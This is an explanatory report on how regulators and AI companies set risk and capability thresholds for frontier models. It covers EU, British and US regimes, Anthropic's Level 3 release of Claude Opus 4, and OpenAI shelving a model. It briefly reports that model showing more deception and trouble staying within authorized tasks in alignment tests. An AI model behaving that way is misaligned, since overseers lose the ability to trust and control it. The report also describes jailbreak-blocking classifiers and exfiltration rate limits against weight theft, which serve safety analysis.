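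On paper, this too is permission by default, but in June it worked more like a precautionary veto, with no published safety target or standard of proof. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. The government may have had good reasons to intervene, but the public can't tell whether it is being too strict or too lax.

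### Britain's missing definition

British law is much stricter about self-driving taxis than about frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Others are that there is no power to stop a release and there are no adequate safeguards for irreversible releases.

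Britain has the AI Security Institute, which the committee calls an internationally recognized center for testing models. But the institute isn't a regulator, and a company can decline to show it a model before release. If the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does, nothing guarantees that anyone will act on the disagreement. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

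Britain's nuclear industry has a definition of acceptable risk, which frontier AI lacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If Parliament set similar thresholds for frontier models, nobody could yet show whether a model's risk fell above or below them. Parliament could more usefully begin by listing the harms that matter most and deciding who has the final say when the institute and a developer disagree.

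On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham put forward four principles in an exchange with members of Parliament, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends. Burnham also quoted a letter from the institute, whose staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The principles would produce better evidence, but they don't define an acceptable risk, so the first gap on the committee's list remains.

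The table sets the laws and official arrangements side by side.

| Regime | Safety target | Standard of proof | Burden of proof | When evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from late 2027) | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Test thresholds that the provider defines in advance | Provider | No sale until the provider has tested the system and accepted the risk |
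| EU code, general-purpose models | The company's own risk criteria | No fixed level, but a safety margin for doubt | Company | A wider margin, more safeguards or no release |
| Britain, self-driving cars | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | The government's judgement, mainly of driving behavior | Company | A person stays responsible for the driving |
| California and New York | None in law; the company publishes its own framework | None | The state, which must show a breach | Release goes ahead |
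| US federal access to models | None published | None published | Unclear | Release usually goes ahead, but the government may step in |
| Britain, frontier models | None | None | Nobody | Release goes ahead |

None of these regimes requires near-perfect safety for AI. Calls for it come mainly from campaigners and researchers.

### How capability thresholds stand in for risk

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. They could define these by risk, by a model's capabilities or in other ways, but developers have mostly used capabilities. A *risk threshold* limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds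 are better in principle, because risk is what people care about, but that capability thresholds are more useful for now, because testers can measure an ability far more reliably than the probability of a disaster.

They recommend that companies derive the second kind of threshold from the first. Suppose a company will accept an increase of at most one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. It expects 20 groups a year to try to use its model for this purpose. One laboratory step defeats almost everyone, and a group that gets past it still has only a one-in-10,000 chance of completing the rest. If the model gets an extra fraction *q* of the groups past that step, the added risk is about

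20 × *q* × 1/10,000.

This stays within the company's limit as long as *q* is no more than 5%. The company can now measure whether the model raises the share of novices who complete the step by more than five percentage points. If it does, the company needs better safeguards. A filter that stopped 90% of the groups would leave two, so the company could tolerate a *q* of up to 50%.

The weak point is the guess about the number of groups. If there were 200, the threshold for *q* would drop to 0.5%. Even if nobody in a trial succeeded, the rule of three implies that it would need 600 volunteers to support the claim that *q* is below that threshold. Koessler and her colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them.

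They also warn that fixing a risk limit in advance gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates, even though it makes it harder for the company to talk itself into accepting a higher risk later. That incentive is one argument for involving regulators, whom they consider the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

In 2024, companies seemed to have no clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. If a company publishes a capability threshold without the risk it corresponds to, outsiders can check whether a model has crossed the threshold, but not whether the threshold is set at the right level.

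### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer applying such a threshold when its tests were inconclusive. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these safeguards into levels, with Level 3 for models able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making, obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

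The policy also treated doubt as a reason not to release a model with ordinary protections. Anthropic explained when it announced the decision that Level 3 applied to a model that reached the threshold and to one it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the Level 3 threshold for Level 2 protections to suffice, but had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. Anthropic expected a later model to come close to the threshold soon, so it started preparing Level 3 protections before it knew whether it would need them.

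Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, including tests of whether it could help someone acquire a virus. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had examined. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic could not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said that the closer a model comes to one, the longer it takes to find out. Anthropic ruled out the need for Level 4 and released Opus 4 under Level 3. It continued testing and said it might remove the Level 3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

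The most important new protection was a set of *classifiers*, separate language models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. It designed them mainly to stop *universal jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. Making a weapon takes prolonged, repeated help, so Anthropic did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

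Because Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed, it also reviewed conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and planned to fix weaknesses within days or weeks. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions from some filters.

Level 3 also covered theft of the model's weights, and Anthropic used more than 100 security measures to protect against it. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which slows theft because the files are so large. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were ten gigabytes an hour, a thief would need 200 hours, or more than eight days, to copy them, giving the company time to notice. The limits in 2025 were preliminary, and Anthropic hoped to lower them until it became very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

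The decision closely follows the argument for caution when data are scarce. The tests were inconclusive, the possible loss was enormous, and the precautions had fairly small drawbacks, since they added moderate computing costs and blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic also said what would lead it to relax the precautions. It did not demand near-perfect safety, and wrote that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect". Its testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might work, and it had identified fixes for them. The decision would have been much harder if the only available precaution had been to keep the model off the market.

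Anthropic wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and judged the results itself. In the same month, it narrowed the Level 3 security requirements so that they no longer included protecting the model weights from the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have been right that no company could yet provide that protection, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the company first applied it.

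In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which separates the safeguards it will use whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company dropped its broad commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if less careful ones carried on. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. The new version includes more of Anthropic's reasoning, but fewer of its commitments are binding.

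### Models that companies held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

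This differs from the decision on Opus 4 because Anthropic's tests were inconclusive, whereas OpenAI's tests found a fault. Even someone who favored a good-enough standard and saw no need for precaution would hold back a model that had failed. The episode does show that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of its own tests. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

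Anthropic's delay in training its next model is closer to precaution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

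Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay of at least 42 days would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because other developers continue their work and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research.

The delay makes more sense as a way to protect one model than as a way to give society time to prepare, for which two or three days would be almost useless. Six weeks may be enough to close a weakness that a thief could use, or to correct a training method that rewards bad behavior, and those benefits don't depend on what competitors do. Whether the delay was worthwhile will depend on what Anthropic fixes before January. The break-ins during security tests earlier in the year suggest that there were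 weaknesses to fix.

### Companies that move their own thresholds

Critics of these policies object that a company can change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did in its revisions of May 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI also revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each change had a defensible reason, but together they suggest that voluntary thresholds are least reliable when competition is most intense, which is also when people need them most.

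Defenders can reply that the first thresholds were guesses, and that a company that could never revise them would be stuck with its early mistakes. Koessler and her colleagues similarly warn against locking in safety measures too soon. A revision is easier to defend if it responds to new evidence about the danger than to a competitor's progress. It is also more credible if the company makes it well before any of its models comes close to the threshold.

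Outsiders need information to tell these cases apart, and some rules now help. The EU's code requires companies to record how and why they change their frameworks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification for any significant change. But companies still control much of the evidence. Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, complained in his exchange with Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

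Disclosure also leaves the decision with the company. Under SB 53, a developer that raises its threshold has to explain why but doesn't need anyone's approval. In Europe, the Commission can challenge a company's reasoning and restrict its model, but it has had that power for only about four months. Britain's rule for self-driving cars is stronger in this respect, because a carmaker can't redefine "a careful and competent driver" after a disappointing test.
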